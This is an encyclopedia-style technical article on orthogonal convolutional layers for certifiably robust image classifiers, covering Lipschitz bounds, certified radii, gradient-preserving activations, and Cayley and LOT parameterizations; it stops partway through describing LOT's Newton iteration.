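# Orthogonal and semidefinite-parameterized convolutional layers

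## Lipschitz constants, robustness certificates and convolutions as matrices

Orthogonal and semidefinite-parameterized convolutional layers are neural network layers, used mostly in image classifiers, that cannot enlarge a change in their input, whatever parameter values they learn. An orthogonal layer has this property because its weight matrix preserves lengths, and a semidefinite-parameterized layer has it because its weights satisfy a matrix inequality by construction. Unlike an ordinary network, a network built from these layers provides a guarantee with each prediction: a single run gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter the predicted class.

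Interest in such guarantees comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's classification. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), plots an example using one image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, gave the right class a lead of 10.2 over its nearest rival, but a shift of about 0.07 in Euclidean distance wiped out that lead. Training on attacked images makes networks harder to fool but proves nothing about untried attacks. Exact verification provides a proof, but the problem is NP-complete for networks with ReLU activations (max(0, x), applied to each number). Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, scales better, but it requires many runs per prediction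 and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

### The Lipschitz constant and the product bound

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

Here ‖·‖ is the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm. A function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 is 1-Lipschitz, so it never increases the distance between two points.

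The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer x ↦ Wx + b is the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm. This is the most that W can stretch a vector, and b has no effect because it cancels in the difference between two outputs. Activations also have Lipschitz constants, and ReLU's is 1. For the sigmoid, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves a constant of 1/4, improving on the valid but loose bound of 1 in earlier literature.

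If g has Lipschitz constant L₁ and f has Lipschitz constant L₂, then g stretches the distance between two inputs x and x′ by at most a factor of L₁, and f stretches the distance between g(x) and g(x′) by at most a factor of L₂. The composition f∘g therefore has a constant of at most L₁·L₂, and a deep network has a constant of at most the product of its layers' constants.

This product can be far larger than the true constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next one stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has constant 2, so the product bound is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. For ten such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1, but the bound is over a million. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato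 and Sugiyama (2018) reported that the layer-by-layer bound for a small network trained in the usual way was about 40 times the largest slope they could find. Since a search for steep slopes can only underestimate the true constant, 40 may overstate the looseness, but hardly by enough to make the bound tight.

A square matrix Q is orthogonal when QᵀQ = QQᵀ = I, or equivalently when all its singular values equal 1. Then ‖Qx‖ = ‖x‖ for every x. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound of 1 is exact for the composed linear layers, although the activations between them can still shrink distances. When the input and output sizes differ, a layer can use a semi-orthogonal matrix U instead. If the output is larger than the input, UᵀU = I and U preserves every length. If the output is smaller, UUᵀ = I and U is still 1-Lipschitz, but it maps some nonzero vectors to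 zero. Orthogonal layers also preserve the length of the gradient during backpropagation, which matters a good deal for accuracy.

### From a margin to a certified radius

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores, with Lipschitz constant at most L, and let t be the predicted class. The margin is the score of t minus the highest other score:

M(x) = F_t(x) − max over i ≠ t of F_i(x).

Suppose someone adds a perturbation δ to the input. The score vector then moves by some vector v with ‖v‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. The lead of class t over a rival i changes by v_t − v_i, the inner product of v with a vector that has +1 in place t, −1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead shrinks by at most √2·‖v‖ ≤ √2·L·‖δ‖. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as

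‖δ‖ < M(x) / (√2·L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this certificate. The factor is √2 rather than 2 because either score can move by L‖δ‖ on its own, but both cannot do so at once. The Euclidean norm of the change in the scores is at most L‖δ‖, so an attacker reduces the margin most by lowering the winning score and raising the rival score by L‖δ‖/√2 each.

If a 1-Lipschitz network gives an image the scores 2.1 for cat, 1.6 for dog and −0.3 for ship, the margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354. At that distance, the worst case is a tie, with cat and dog both at 1.85. If the best available Lipschitz bound on the network were L = 40 instead of 1, the certified radius for the same scores would be about 0.009.

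Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a tighter version for networks whose last layer computes score i as the inner product of a weight vector w_i with features that are L′-Lipschitz in the input. This version replaces √2·L with ‖w_t − w_i‖·L′ for each rival class i and takes the smallest resulting radius. The two versions agree when the w_i are orthonormal, because orthonormal vectors are √2 apart.

A large certified radius requires large margins as well as a small Lipschitz constant, and ordinary training does not aim for large margins under a fixed constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues added √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class during training, so that the correct class's score had to exceed the others by the margin that certifies radius c. On their small network, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. The bound's looseness also fell, from a factor of about 40 to 1.42.

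### Certified robust accuracy

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct, so a confidently misclassified input can have a large certified radius. The usual measure, certified robust accuracy at radius ε, is therefore the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius exceeds ε. If the margin M is taken relative to the true class, this is the share of inputs with M > √2·L·ε. At ε = 0 it is ordinary accuracy, usually called clean accuracy.

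On CIFAR-10 the usual radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, with each colour value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A 1-Lipschitz network needs margins of about 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 to certify them, so the cat image above is certified at the first two radii but not the third. Within radius 36/255, an attacker can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a step each. Both changes are too small for a person to notice.

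The radius 36/255 comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong et al., 2018), which sought an ℓ2 ball with roughly the volume of the box in which every value may change by 2/255. Its formula multiplies 2/255 by √(d/π), where d is the input dimension. This gives 36/255 if d counts the 1,024 pixels, but about 62/255 if d counts all 3,072 colour values, so the radius is best treated as a convention. The other two radii, 72/255 and 108/255, are double and triple the first.

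Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) reports both for an orthogonal network on CIFAR-10. The network classified 72.2% of clean images correctly. At a perturbation radius of 36/255, its certified accuracy was 58.3% and its accuracy under a gradient-based attack was 64.1%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two.

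All of this assumes that L really is an upper bound. An estimate of the norm that comes out too low inflates every radius.

### A convolution is a large matrix with few free entries

Image networks seldom use arbitrary matrices. They use convolutions, which compute each output value from a small window of the input and apply the same weights at every position. The input has several channels (a colour image has three, inner layers often have hundreds), and the kernel holds one small window of weights for each pair of input and output channels. In one dimension, output channel c at position r is

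Y_c(r) = Σ_d Σ_p K_cd(p) · X_d(r + p),

where d runs over the input channels and p over the window. Near the border the window runs off the image. Circular padding wraps around to the opposite side, whereas most practical layers fill in zeros. The circular case is an approximation to the other, and the two differ in which orthogonal kernels they permit.

A convolution is linear, so it can be written as a matrix. With one channel, three positions and circular padding, the rows of this matrix are (a₀, a₁, a₂), (a₂, a₀, a₁) and (a₁, a₂, a₀). Each row is the previous one shifted by one position, which makes the matrix circulant. For two-dimensional images with many channels, the matrix has one block for each pair of input and output channels, and each block is a circulant arrangement of circulant matrices. On a 32×32 feature map with 64 channels in and out, the matrix is 65,536 × 65,536. Each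 of its more than four billion entries is either zero or one of the 36,864 weights of a 3×3 kernel. If the numbers of input and output channels differ, the matrix is rectangular and can at best be semi-orthogonal. Whether its rows or its columns can be orthonormal depends on which dimension is larger, as *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) explains.

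Nobody wants to compute singular values of a matrix that size directly, and with circular padding nobody has to. Feed the layer a pure wave, so that channel d holds v_d·e^{iθr} at position r. Substituting this into the formula gives

Y_c(r) = e^{iθr} · Σ_d P_cd(θ)·v_d, with P_cd(θ) = Σ_p K_cd(p)·e^{iθp}.

When the input is a wave of frequency θ with channel amplitudes v, the output is a wave of the same frequency, so different frequencies never mix. The layer only multiplies the vector v by a c×c complex matrix P(θ), where c is now the number of channels. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any image as a sum of such waves and, with the right scaling, preserves lengths. The matrix of the whole convolution therefore has the same singular values as the small matrices P(θ) taken together.

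Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) proved this for two-dimensional convolutions with many channels in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, and showed that two lines of NumPy code can compute all the singular values. An n×n feature map with c channels has n² frequencies, and the running time grows as n²c²(c + log n), compared with n⁶c³ for decomposing the full matrix directly. In the example with 64 channels, this means decomposing 1,024 matrices of size 64×64, which takes about a million times less work, ignoring constant factors.

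The convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when no P(θ) has a singular value above 1. It is orthogonal exactly when every P(θ) is unitary, meaning P*P = I, where * is the conjugate transpose. *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework* (2021) proves the orthogonality criterion for θ ranging over all real frequencies; in signal processing, a P that is unitary at all of them is called paraunitary. An n×n image samples only n frequencies in each direction, but for a kernel of width k, checking that P is unitary at those frequencies is enough when n is at least 2k − 1, because the entries of P*P are trigonometric polynomials with only 2k − 1 coefficients in each direction.

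### Why an orthogonal kernel does not make an orthogonal convolution

Making the rows of a reshaped kernel orthonormal does not generally make the convolution orthogonal. The reshaped kernel is a matrix with one row per output channel, and each row contains all the weights that feed that channel. This shortcut is tempting because the matrix is small and many methods can make its rows orthonormal.

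The smallest example of a kernel that is orthogonal when reshaped into a matrix but not as a convolution has one channel and two weights, (1/√2, 1/√2). The reshaped matrix is a single row of norm 1, so its only singular value is 1. The convolution adds each value to its neighbour and divides the sum by √2. It maps the constant signal (1, 1, 1, 1) to (√2, √2, √2, √2), a gain of √2, and the alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1) to zero, while preserving the norm of (1, 0, −1, 0). The gain at frequency θ is √2·|cos(θ/2)|, which ranges from 0 to √2. Giving the kernel unit norm fixes only the average of the squared gains over all frequencies, which is (2 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1 for signals with four entries.

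So the layer can enlarge a perturbation by 41% and destroy information. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) states more generally that kernel orthogonality is necessary but not sufficient for an orthogonal convolution.

The reshaped kernel still gives a bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues show that the layer's true norm lies between the norm of the reshaped kernel and √m times that norm, where m is the number of windows that contain any one input value. The two-weight kernel has m = 2 and reaches the upper bound. A 3×3 kernel with stride 1 has m = 9, so if its reshaped norm is at most 1, dividing its weights by 3 guarantees that the layer's norm is at most 1. But this can shrink signals unnecessarily. A kernel that only shifts the image already has a gain of 1, and the division reduces it to 1/3, so ten such layers would shrink every signal by a factor of 59,049. When Li and colleagues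 trained networks with this rescaling, many singular values ended up near 0.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves that a one-channel convolution with circular padding and stride 1 preserves lengths only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image or flip the sign of its values.

A convolution with more than one channel can average neighbours and still be orthogonal. Suppose a layer has two channels and a window of two weights, A and I − A, where A is the 2×2 matrix whose entries are all 1/2. From input channel 1, output channel 1 receives the average (x_r + x_{r+1})/2, much as with the two-weight kernel, and output channel 2 receives (x_r − x_{r+1})/2, which keeps the alternating part that averaging removes. The frequency matrix A + e^{iθ}(I − A) is unitary for every θ because A is an orthogonal projection. Li and colleagues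 build their orthogonal convolutions from pieces of this kind.

### Three places to impose the constraint

Brau and colleagues classify the methods by where they impose the constraint. Some add a penalty to the training loss, such as (β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖² with the Frobenius norm. The penalty pulls the weights towards orthogonality, but it trades off against the classification loss and does not guarantee that the final weights are orthogonal. A parameterization instead trains unconstrained parameters θ and computes the weights as W = Φ(θ), where Φ is a fixed map whose outputs all satisfy the constraint. For instance, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is always orthogonal. The Lipschitz bound then holds at every step of training, but training must evaluate Φ and differentiate through it each time the weights change.

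The remaining option is to optimize on the manifold, the curved set of all orthogonal matrices. The optimizer drops the part of the gradient that points off the set and moves the weight matrix along the set, so the network needs no map Φ. Hu and colleagues train this way. But Brau and colleagues know of no such update for convolutional kernels, and Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by not learning convolutions. They instead shift some channels by one position and mix the channels with ordinary orthogonal matrices.

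## Why layers should preserve gradient norm, and the activations that do

A network can satisfy the norm bound in every layer and still have small certified radii. The bound limits how fast the scores can change, and the certified radius is calculated as if they changed at that limit all the way to the decision boundary. If they change more slowly, an image at a given distance from the boundary has a smaller margin and therefore a smaller certified radius.

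The length of a score's gradient is the score's slope in its steepest direction. Backpropagation starts at the output and multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each layer's Jacobian (its matrix of partial derivatives). If no Jacobian has a singular value above 1, each multiplication preserves or shortens the gradient. Twenty layers that each keep 95% of its length leave 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 of it. If the margin grows at that rate, an image at distance 1 from the boundary gets a certified radius of only 0.36.

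A layer does harm when it passes one direction at full strength, which keeps its Lipschitz constant at 1, but weakens the directions that matter for the classification. Shrinking all directions equally would do no harm, because the certificate could use a smaller L. If each of 20 layers multiplied every vector by 0.95, L would be 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36 instead of 1. A square orthogonal layer weakens no direction. If the activations also have orthogonal Jacobians, then so does the whole stack, and the product bound of 1 is exact at every input. Layers with orthogonal Jacobians are gradient norm preserving.

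Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by Wᵀ, so a semi-orthogonal layer preserves the gradient's norm when its output is no larger than its input. If the output is larger, the layer can discard part of the gradient.

With only two classes, a classifier needs just one 1-Lipschitz function F, whose sign gives the class and whose absolute value |F(x)| is a certified radius. The best possible certificate is the distance from x to the boundary, and Brau and colleagues point out that the gradient of this distance has length exactly 1 almost everywhere. Wherever the gradient of F is shorter than 1, F grows more slowly than the distance.

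Small gradients also hurt training. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) argue in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* that the layers nearest the input receive the smallest gradients and so learn slowly. Li and colleagues designed their orthogonal convolutions to prevent this shrinkage, which they call gradient attenuation.

Research on initialization had already reached a similar idea, called dynamical isometry, in which the singular values of a network's input-output Jacobian all lie close to 1. Pennington and colleagues showed in 2017 that starting a network in this state can speed up training by orders of magnitude, and Xiao and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to very deep convolutional networks. But initialization sets only the starting weights, which can lose this property as they change, whereas an orthogonal parameterization keeps the linear layers orthogonal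 throughout training.

### What a norm-bounded ReLU network cannot represent

Even with orthogonal weights, a network can shrink the gradient through its activation, as ReLU does whenever a unit's input is negative. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) studied networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and an elementwise activation that never decreases and is 1-Lipschitz, such as ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. They proved that if the gradient of such a network has norm 1 almost everywhere, the network is a linear function plus a constant.

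The proof works backwards from the output. The gradient is a product W·D·J, where W is the last weight matrix (a single row), D is the diagonal matrix of the activation's slopes d_i, and J is the Jacobian of everything before. No factor can increase length, so a gradient of length 1 requires both W and WD to have length 1. Subtracting their squared lengths gives

Σ_i (1 − d_i²) · w_i² = 0.

The slopes lie between 0 and 1, so no term is negative and every term must be zero. Either w_i = 0 and the unit has no effect on the output, or d_i = 1 and the activation only adds a constant. The last two weight matrices therefore merge into one. Repeating this step merges the remaining matrices one by one until the whole network is one linear map.

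ReLU networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 cannot represent the absolute value |x|, because it has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero and is not linear. Writing |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) takes weights (1, −1) in one layer and (1, 1) in the next, both with norm √2. Dividing each by √2 to meet the constraint gives |x|/2, which has half the slope.

If a two-class norm-bounded ReLU network had exact certificates at every input, its score would have a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. By the theorem, the score would then be linear and the decision boundary flat.

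Anil and colleagues proved that if a network with norm-bounded weights has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, each weight matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. Requiring orthogonal weights therefore doesn't limit which of these functions the network can represent.

To measure the practical effect, they trained networks to estimate the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference in average value that any 1-Lipschitz function can have between them. They chose pairs of distributions for which the distance is 1 and the best function is a cone with slope 1, which generalizes the absolute value function to higher dimensions. With 128 input dimensions and three layers, ReLU networks reached 0.51, while MaxMin networks, which replace ReLU with an activation that sorts pairs of numbers,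 reached 0.87. With seven layers, the estimates rose to 0.60 and 0.95.

A second experiment separates the effect of the weights from that of the activation. Anil and colleagues estimated the distance between real MNIST images (handwritten digits) and the output of a trained image generator. Each network gives a lower bound on this distance, so a larger estimate is better. With ReLU and spectral normalization, which only divides each matrix by its largest singular value, the estimate was 0.95. Changing only the activation to MaxMin gave 1.36, and keeping ReLU but making the weights orthonormal gave 1.40. Both changes together gave 2.16, so neither change makes the other unnecessary.

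Classifiers do not need a slope of 1 everywhere, so these tests may exaggerate the problem for them. But when the same researchers trained MNIST classifiers with orthonormal weights and a Lipschitz constant of at most 10, the steepest slopes of the ReLU networks on the training data were closer to 8, while those of networks with sorting activations were much nearer to 10. Tightening the constraint also made more ReLU units positive most of the time. In the worst case, about 10% of the units were active on every input and so contributed no nonlinearity.

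### Activations that preserve the gradient

The proof fails for activations that act on several values together or that can decrease. GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues proposed, splits a layer's values into groups of k and sorts each group. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) puts the largest value first, so with k = 4 the group (3, −1, 0, 2) becomes (3, 2, 0, −1). Sorting only rearranges the values, so the Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which is orthogonal.

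With k = 2 the activation is called MaxMin:

MaxMin(x, y) = (max(x, y), min(x, y)).

A norm-bounded MaxMin network can reproduce any norm-bounded ReLU network, because the first entry of MaxMin(x, 0) is ReLU(x). Sorting larger groups can make a network more expressive at a given depth. Sorting the whole layer solved the cone problem perfectly at both depths, but Anil and colleagues found that it was often harder to train.

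MaxMin is an absolute value seen from a different angle, literally. Rotate the pair (x, y) by 45 degrees, which gives

((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2).

Take the absolute value of the first entry, leave the second alone, and rotate back. The result is

((x + y + |x − y|)/2, (x + y − |x − y|)/2),

which is (max(x, y), min(x, y)). For example, (1, 3) rotates to (−1.41, 2.83), the absolute value changes this to (1.41, 2.83), and rotating back gives (3, 1). Geometrically, MaxMin folds the plane along the line x = y. The rotations are orthogonal, so neighbouring orthogonal layers can absorb them, and a MaxMin network is equivalent to one that takes the absolute value of half its channels.

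Hu and colleagues use this directly in their β-Abs activation. In a layer with d channels,

β-Abs(x)_i = |x_i| if i ≤ βd, and x_i otherwise.

The fraction β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the layer is nonlinear, and β = 0.5 can reproduce MaxMin. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was 72.7% with MaxMin, 72.9% with β = 0.5, 73.2% with β = 0.75 and 72.5% with β = 1. These differences are small, and the one between MaxMin and β = 0.5 cannot come from what the networks can represent. The choice among activations that preserve gradient norm seems to matter little, at least in that architecture.

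Householder activations, which Singla and colleagues introduced, make the fold line trainable. For a vector v of length 1,

σ_v(z) = z if vᵀz > 0, and (I − 2vvᵀ)z otherwise.

The matrix I − 2vvᵀ reflects z in the plane perpendicular to v. The two cases agree on that plane, so the function is continuous, and both Jacobians are orthogonal. With v = (1, −1)/√2, the reflection swaps the two entries, and σ_v is MaxMin. Singla and colleagues also proved that if a continuous function applies one orthogonal matrix on one side of a plane through the origin and a different one on the other side, the two matrices must differ by this reflection. The vector v must have unit length. If it is 5% too long, the reflection stretches vectors along v by about 20%, which breaks the certificate.

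Making v trainable does not expand the set of functions the network can represent, since an orthogonal layer can already turn any fold line into any other, but it may make training easier. Singla and colleagues gained 5.81 percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255, but they combined Householder activations with a training term that encourages larger certificates, so the gain can't be attributed to the activation alone.

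### A function that MaxMin networks miss

Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, proved that networks of 1-Lipschitz layers with any of these activations cannot represent a simple zigzag on the real line, which rises with slope 1, falls with slope −1 between −1/2 and 1/2, and then rises with slope 1 again. Their proof covers every activation with only two linear pieces, such as ReLU and the absolute value. The result extends to MaxMin and Householder activations because orthogonal matrices turn both into absolute values.

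This is because, for large x, the zigzag's values at x and −x differ by 2x − 2, so every layer must preserve almost all of the distance 2x between the two inputs. A unit in the first layer computes cx + b, and its absolute value at x and at −x differs by at most 2|b|, however large x is. To preserve the distance, every unit that takes an absolute value must have c = 0. Its output is then constant, so the layer is linear in x. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the whole network would have to be linear, but the zigzag is not.

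Their N-activation is the zigzag itself with trainable corners. With a the smaller and b the larger of two parameters,

N(x) = x − 2a for x ≤ a, −x for a ≤ x ≤ b, and x − 2b for x ≥ b.

The N-activation's slope is always 1 or −1, so it preserves the gradient's norm. Setting a = b = 0 gives the identity, and sending a to −∞ with b = 0 gives the absolute value. Prach and Lampert proved that networks with this activation can represent every 1-Lipschitz, piecewise linear function from the real line to itself, with layers two units wide. A function with k corners needs k + 5 linear layers.

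The impossibility proof relies on inputs that go to infinity, but pixel values are bounded. Prach and Lampert therefore also trained small networks to fit the zigzag between −3 and 3, and concluded that MaxMin networks could not approximate it well there either. For image classification, they claim only that the N-activation is a competitive replacement for MaxMin.

### Approximation theorems and what they leave open

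The positive results come from what Anil and colleagues called a restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem. Suppose a set of 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed, bounded region contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. Suppose also that, for any two points and any pair of values a 1-Lipschitz function could take there, some member takes those values. Then the set contains functions as close as desired to any 1-Lipschitz function with one output. Anil and colleagues applied the theorem to GroupSort networks, obtaining the maximum of two networks by running them side by side and applying MaxMin to their outputs.

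Running two networks side by side requires giving each a copy of the input, and copying x into (x, x) multiplies its length by √2. Anil and colleagues avoided the problem by bounding the weights in a different norm, which keeps each hidden unit a 1-Lipschitz function of the input but lets the layer as a whole stretch Euclidean distances. They left open whether GroupSort networks whose layers all have spectral norm at most 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, and reported finding no counterexample. The zigzag is evidence that counterexamples exist, at least for MaxMin.

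ReLU can also escape the theorem against it. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

x ↦ x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2,

a form that convex potential layers (CPL) also use. These layers are 1-Lipschitz, and the theorem of Anil and colleagues does not cover them because the input also bypasses the activation. Murari and colleagues proved that networks built from them can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed, bounded region. So neither ReLU nor the lack of exact gradient preservation in a layer type rules out full expressiveness.

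However, the proof uses gradient-preserving steps, so it does not show that a network can do without them. It writes a piecewise linear function as a maximum of minimums of linear functions and computes it with a series of MaxMin steps. The layer is MaxMin when τ = 2, b = 0 and W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), because it then leaves (x, y) alone when x ≥ y and swaps the entries otherwise.

It also inherits the copying problem. The first version of the theorem puts no norm bound on the initial linear map, and Murari and colleagues say their theory does not cover networks that bound it by 1, as practical ones do. The second version needs only three more channels than the input has. It keeps a copy of the input in the spare channels and computes each linear function when needed. The linear maps between its residual layers can stretch Euclidean distances, although the whole network is 1-Lipschitz.

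Both guarantees cover a single output, but a classifier outputs one score per class. If each score is separately 1-Lipschitz, a perturbation of length ε can lower one by ε and raise another by ε, so the certified radius is M/2 rather than M/√2, about 29% smaller.

Hu and colleagues cite experimental evidence that the almost-orthogonal and residual layers AOL, CPL and SLL become nearly orthogonal when trained for certified accuracy, even though they are not constrained to be orthogonal. This suggests that preserving gradient norm is useful in practice.

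## Orthogonal convolutions computed in the Fourier domain

A circular convolution acts on each frequency separately, so it is enough to make one small matrix per frequency unitary. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, built a trainable layer this way, and later layers kept the procedure and changed mainly the map that makes each matrix unitary. The trainable parameters are an ordinary k×k kernel with no constraint on its values. For an n×n image with c channels in and c channels out, the layer works in four steps:

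1. Fill the kernel out to n×n with zeros and take its Fourier transform over positions. This gives one c×c complex matrix V(θ) for each of the n² frequencies.
2. Turn each V(θ) into a unitary matrix Q(θ).
3. Take the Fourier transform of the image and multiply its vector of channel amplitudes at each frequency by Q(θ).
4. Transform the products back into an image.

The layer is orthogonal because every Q(θ) is unitary. Trockman and Kolter proved that applying their map frequency by frequency gives the same result as applying it to the convolution's full matrix. The full matrix is real and the map keeps real matrices real, so the output image is real even though the intermediate steps use complex numbers.

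When the kernel is real, the matrix at frequency −θ is the complex conjugate of the one at θ, so the layer only needs to process about half of the frequencies. For a 32×32 image, Trockman and Kolter's code processes 544 of the 1,024.

A one-channel signal with three positions is small enough to work by hand. Let the trainable kernel be (0, 1/3, 0), so that V(θ) = e^{iθ}/3 at the frequencies 0°, 120° and 240°. Trockman and Kolter's map first subtracts the conjugate, which gives A(θ) = (2i/3)·sin θ, or 0, i/√3 and −i/√3. It then computes Q(θ) = (1 − A(θ))/(1 + A(θ)), which gives 1, e^{−60°i} and e^{60°i}. The third value is the conjugate of the second, so the layer needn't compute it. Transforming back gives the kernel

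(2/3, −1/3, 2/3).

Its squares add up to 1, and it is perpendicular to its own shifted copies, so the convolution is orthogonal.

The resulting kernel has three non-zero entries. Hu and colleagues proved that a one-channel orthogonal kernel has only one non-zero entry when it is small compared with the image, but this kernel is as wide as the image.

### The Cayley transform

For a square matrix W, the Cayley transform is

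Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with A = W − W*.

The matrix A is skew-Hermitian, meaning A* = −A (for real matrices, skew-symmetric). Its eigenvalues are purely imaginary, so I + A has no zero eigenvalue and is always invertible. Taking the conjugate transpose swaps I − A with I + A. These two matrices commute, so the factors of Q*Q cancel to give the identity.

The 2×2 case shows what the map can reach. Every real skew-symmetric 2×2 matrix has rows (0, a) and (−a, 0), and its Cayley transform has the rows

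(1 − a², −2a)/(1 + a²) and (2a, 1 − a²)/(1 + a²).

This is a rotation by 2·arctan(a). Setting a = 0 gives the identity, a = 1 a quarter-turn, a = 10 a rotation of 168.6° and a = 100 one of 178.9°. No finite a gives the half-turn. The angle also changes more slowly as a grows, at the rate 2/(1 + a²), so a small step in a turns the matrix about a hundredth as far at a = 10 as at a = 0.

The map sends an eigenvalue iμ of A to the point at angle −2·arctan(μ) on the unit circle, so the resulting matrix never has the eigenvalue −1. Every unitary matrix without that eigenvalue comes from exactly one skew-Hermitian A. The map cannot produce a real orthogonal matrix with determinant −1, since such a matrix always has the eigenvalue −1. Training can therefore get arbitrarily close to a half-turn but not to a reflection, such as swapping two channels.

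The restriction applies at every frequency of a convolution. A one-pixel shift negates the alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1), so on an image of even width the shift has eigenvalue −1 and a Cayley layer cannot represent it exactly.

Trockman and Kolter point out that multiplying the Cayley transform by a diagonal matrix of +1s and −1s can recover the missing matrices. Gradient descent cannot learn these signs because they are discrete, and choosing them at random did not improve the results. One sign per channel also does not recover every convolution. For example, the one-pixel shift is still missing because its negation turns a constant signal into its negative, so the Cayley transform cannot produce the negation either.

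The MaxMin activation that Trockman and Kolter used may explain why the signs did not help. It gives the same output for (x, y) and (y, x). If a dense layer's orthogonal matrix has determinant −1, swapping two outputs that MaxMin sorts together changes the determinant to +1 without changing the network's output. The determinant restriction on dense layers followed by MaxMin therefore does not limit the functions the network can compute.

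The size of A matters too, because it sets how far the layer is from the identity. Trockman and Kolter found learning easier when they wrote the kernel as W = g·V/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries and g is a single trainable number.

Only square matrices have a skew-Hermitian part, so unequal channel numbers need an extra step. If a layer has more outputs than inputs, Trockman and Kolter add columns of zeros to make W square, apply the transform and keep the original number of columns. They do not need to invert the larger matrix. If U is the top square block of W and V is the rest, then with B = U − U* + V*V the result is

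(I − B)(I + B)⁻¹ on top and −2V(I + B)⁻¹ below.

With one input, two outputs and real weights, the formula gives the vector ((1 − v²)/(1 + v²), −2v/(1 + v²)), which has length 1 for every v. If a layer has more inputs than outputs, the same formula applies to the transpose.

To test orthogonality, Trockman and Kolter passed random inputs through the Cayley layers of a residual network in 32-bit arithmetic, before and after training. For layers that keep or increase the number of channels, the ratio of output length to input length stayed between 0.99999 and 1.00001. Random inputs mix all directions, so this test could miss one badly scaled direction, but it would catch a widespread failure. For example, the kernel (1/√2, 1/√2) has gains ranging from 0 to √2. On an input with 65,536 values, its ratio would typically differ from 1 by about 0.002, 200 times the largest deviation they found.

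### The inverse square root

Xu, Li and Li (2022), in *LOT*, use a different map, which needs no skew-symmetric matrix:

Q = V(V*V)^(−1/2), or equivalently (VV*)^(−1/2)V for an invertible square V.

Any V can be written as PΣR*, with P and R unitary and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ. The formula gives PR*, which keeps the singular vectors of V and sets every singular value to 1. PR* is the unitary matrix closest to V.

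In LOT, multiplying V by a positive number does not change Q. For the 2×2 matrix with rows (0, a) and (−a, 0), LOT returns the same quarter-turn for every a > 0, whereas Cayley returns a rotation by a different angle for each a. If V is unitary, LOT returns V, so it can produce every orthogonal matrix and, as Xu and colleagues point out, every orthogonal kernel.

This coverage has a drawback in training. Real orthogonal matrices form two disconnected sets, with determinants +1 and −1. LOT covers both because its map is undefined where V is singular. For example, diag(1, 0.01) and diag(1, −0.01) are almost identical, but LOT maps the first to the identity and the second to a reflection. Training can therefore cross from one set to the other only if the orthogonal matrix jumps.

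On an image of even width and height, a convolution has real matrices at four frequencies. If the convolution is orthogonal, each of these matrices has determinant 1 or -1, so orthogonal convolutions with full-width kernels form 16 disconnected sets. LOT can represent convolutions in all 16 sets, while Cayley can represent only those in the set where all four determinants are positive.

Xu and colleagues found that LOT's training loss is very uneven as a function of V and that deep networks were hard to train. They therefore initialized layers with equal numbers of input and output channels to the identity and replaced the layer's output f(x) with the average (x + f(x))/2. Averaging helps, but the resulting layer is no longer exactly orthogonal. For example, if f rotates x by 90°, the average has only 71% of x's length.

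LOT computes the inverse square root by Newton's iteration. With M = VV*, it starts from Y₀ = M and Z₀ = I and repeats

Y_{j+1} = ½·Y_j(3I − Z_jY_j) and Z_{j+1} = ½·(3I − Z_jY_j)Z_j.

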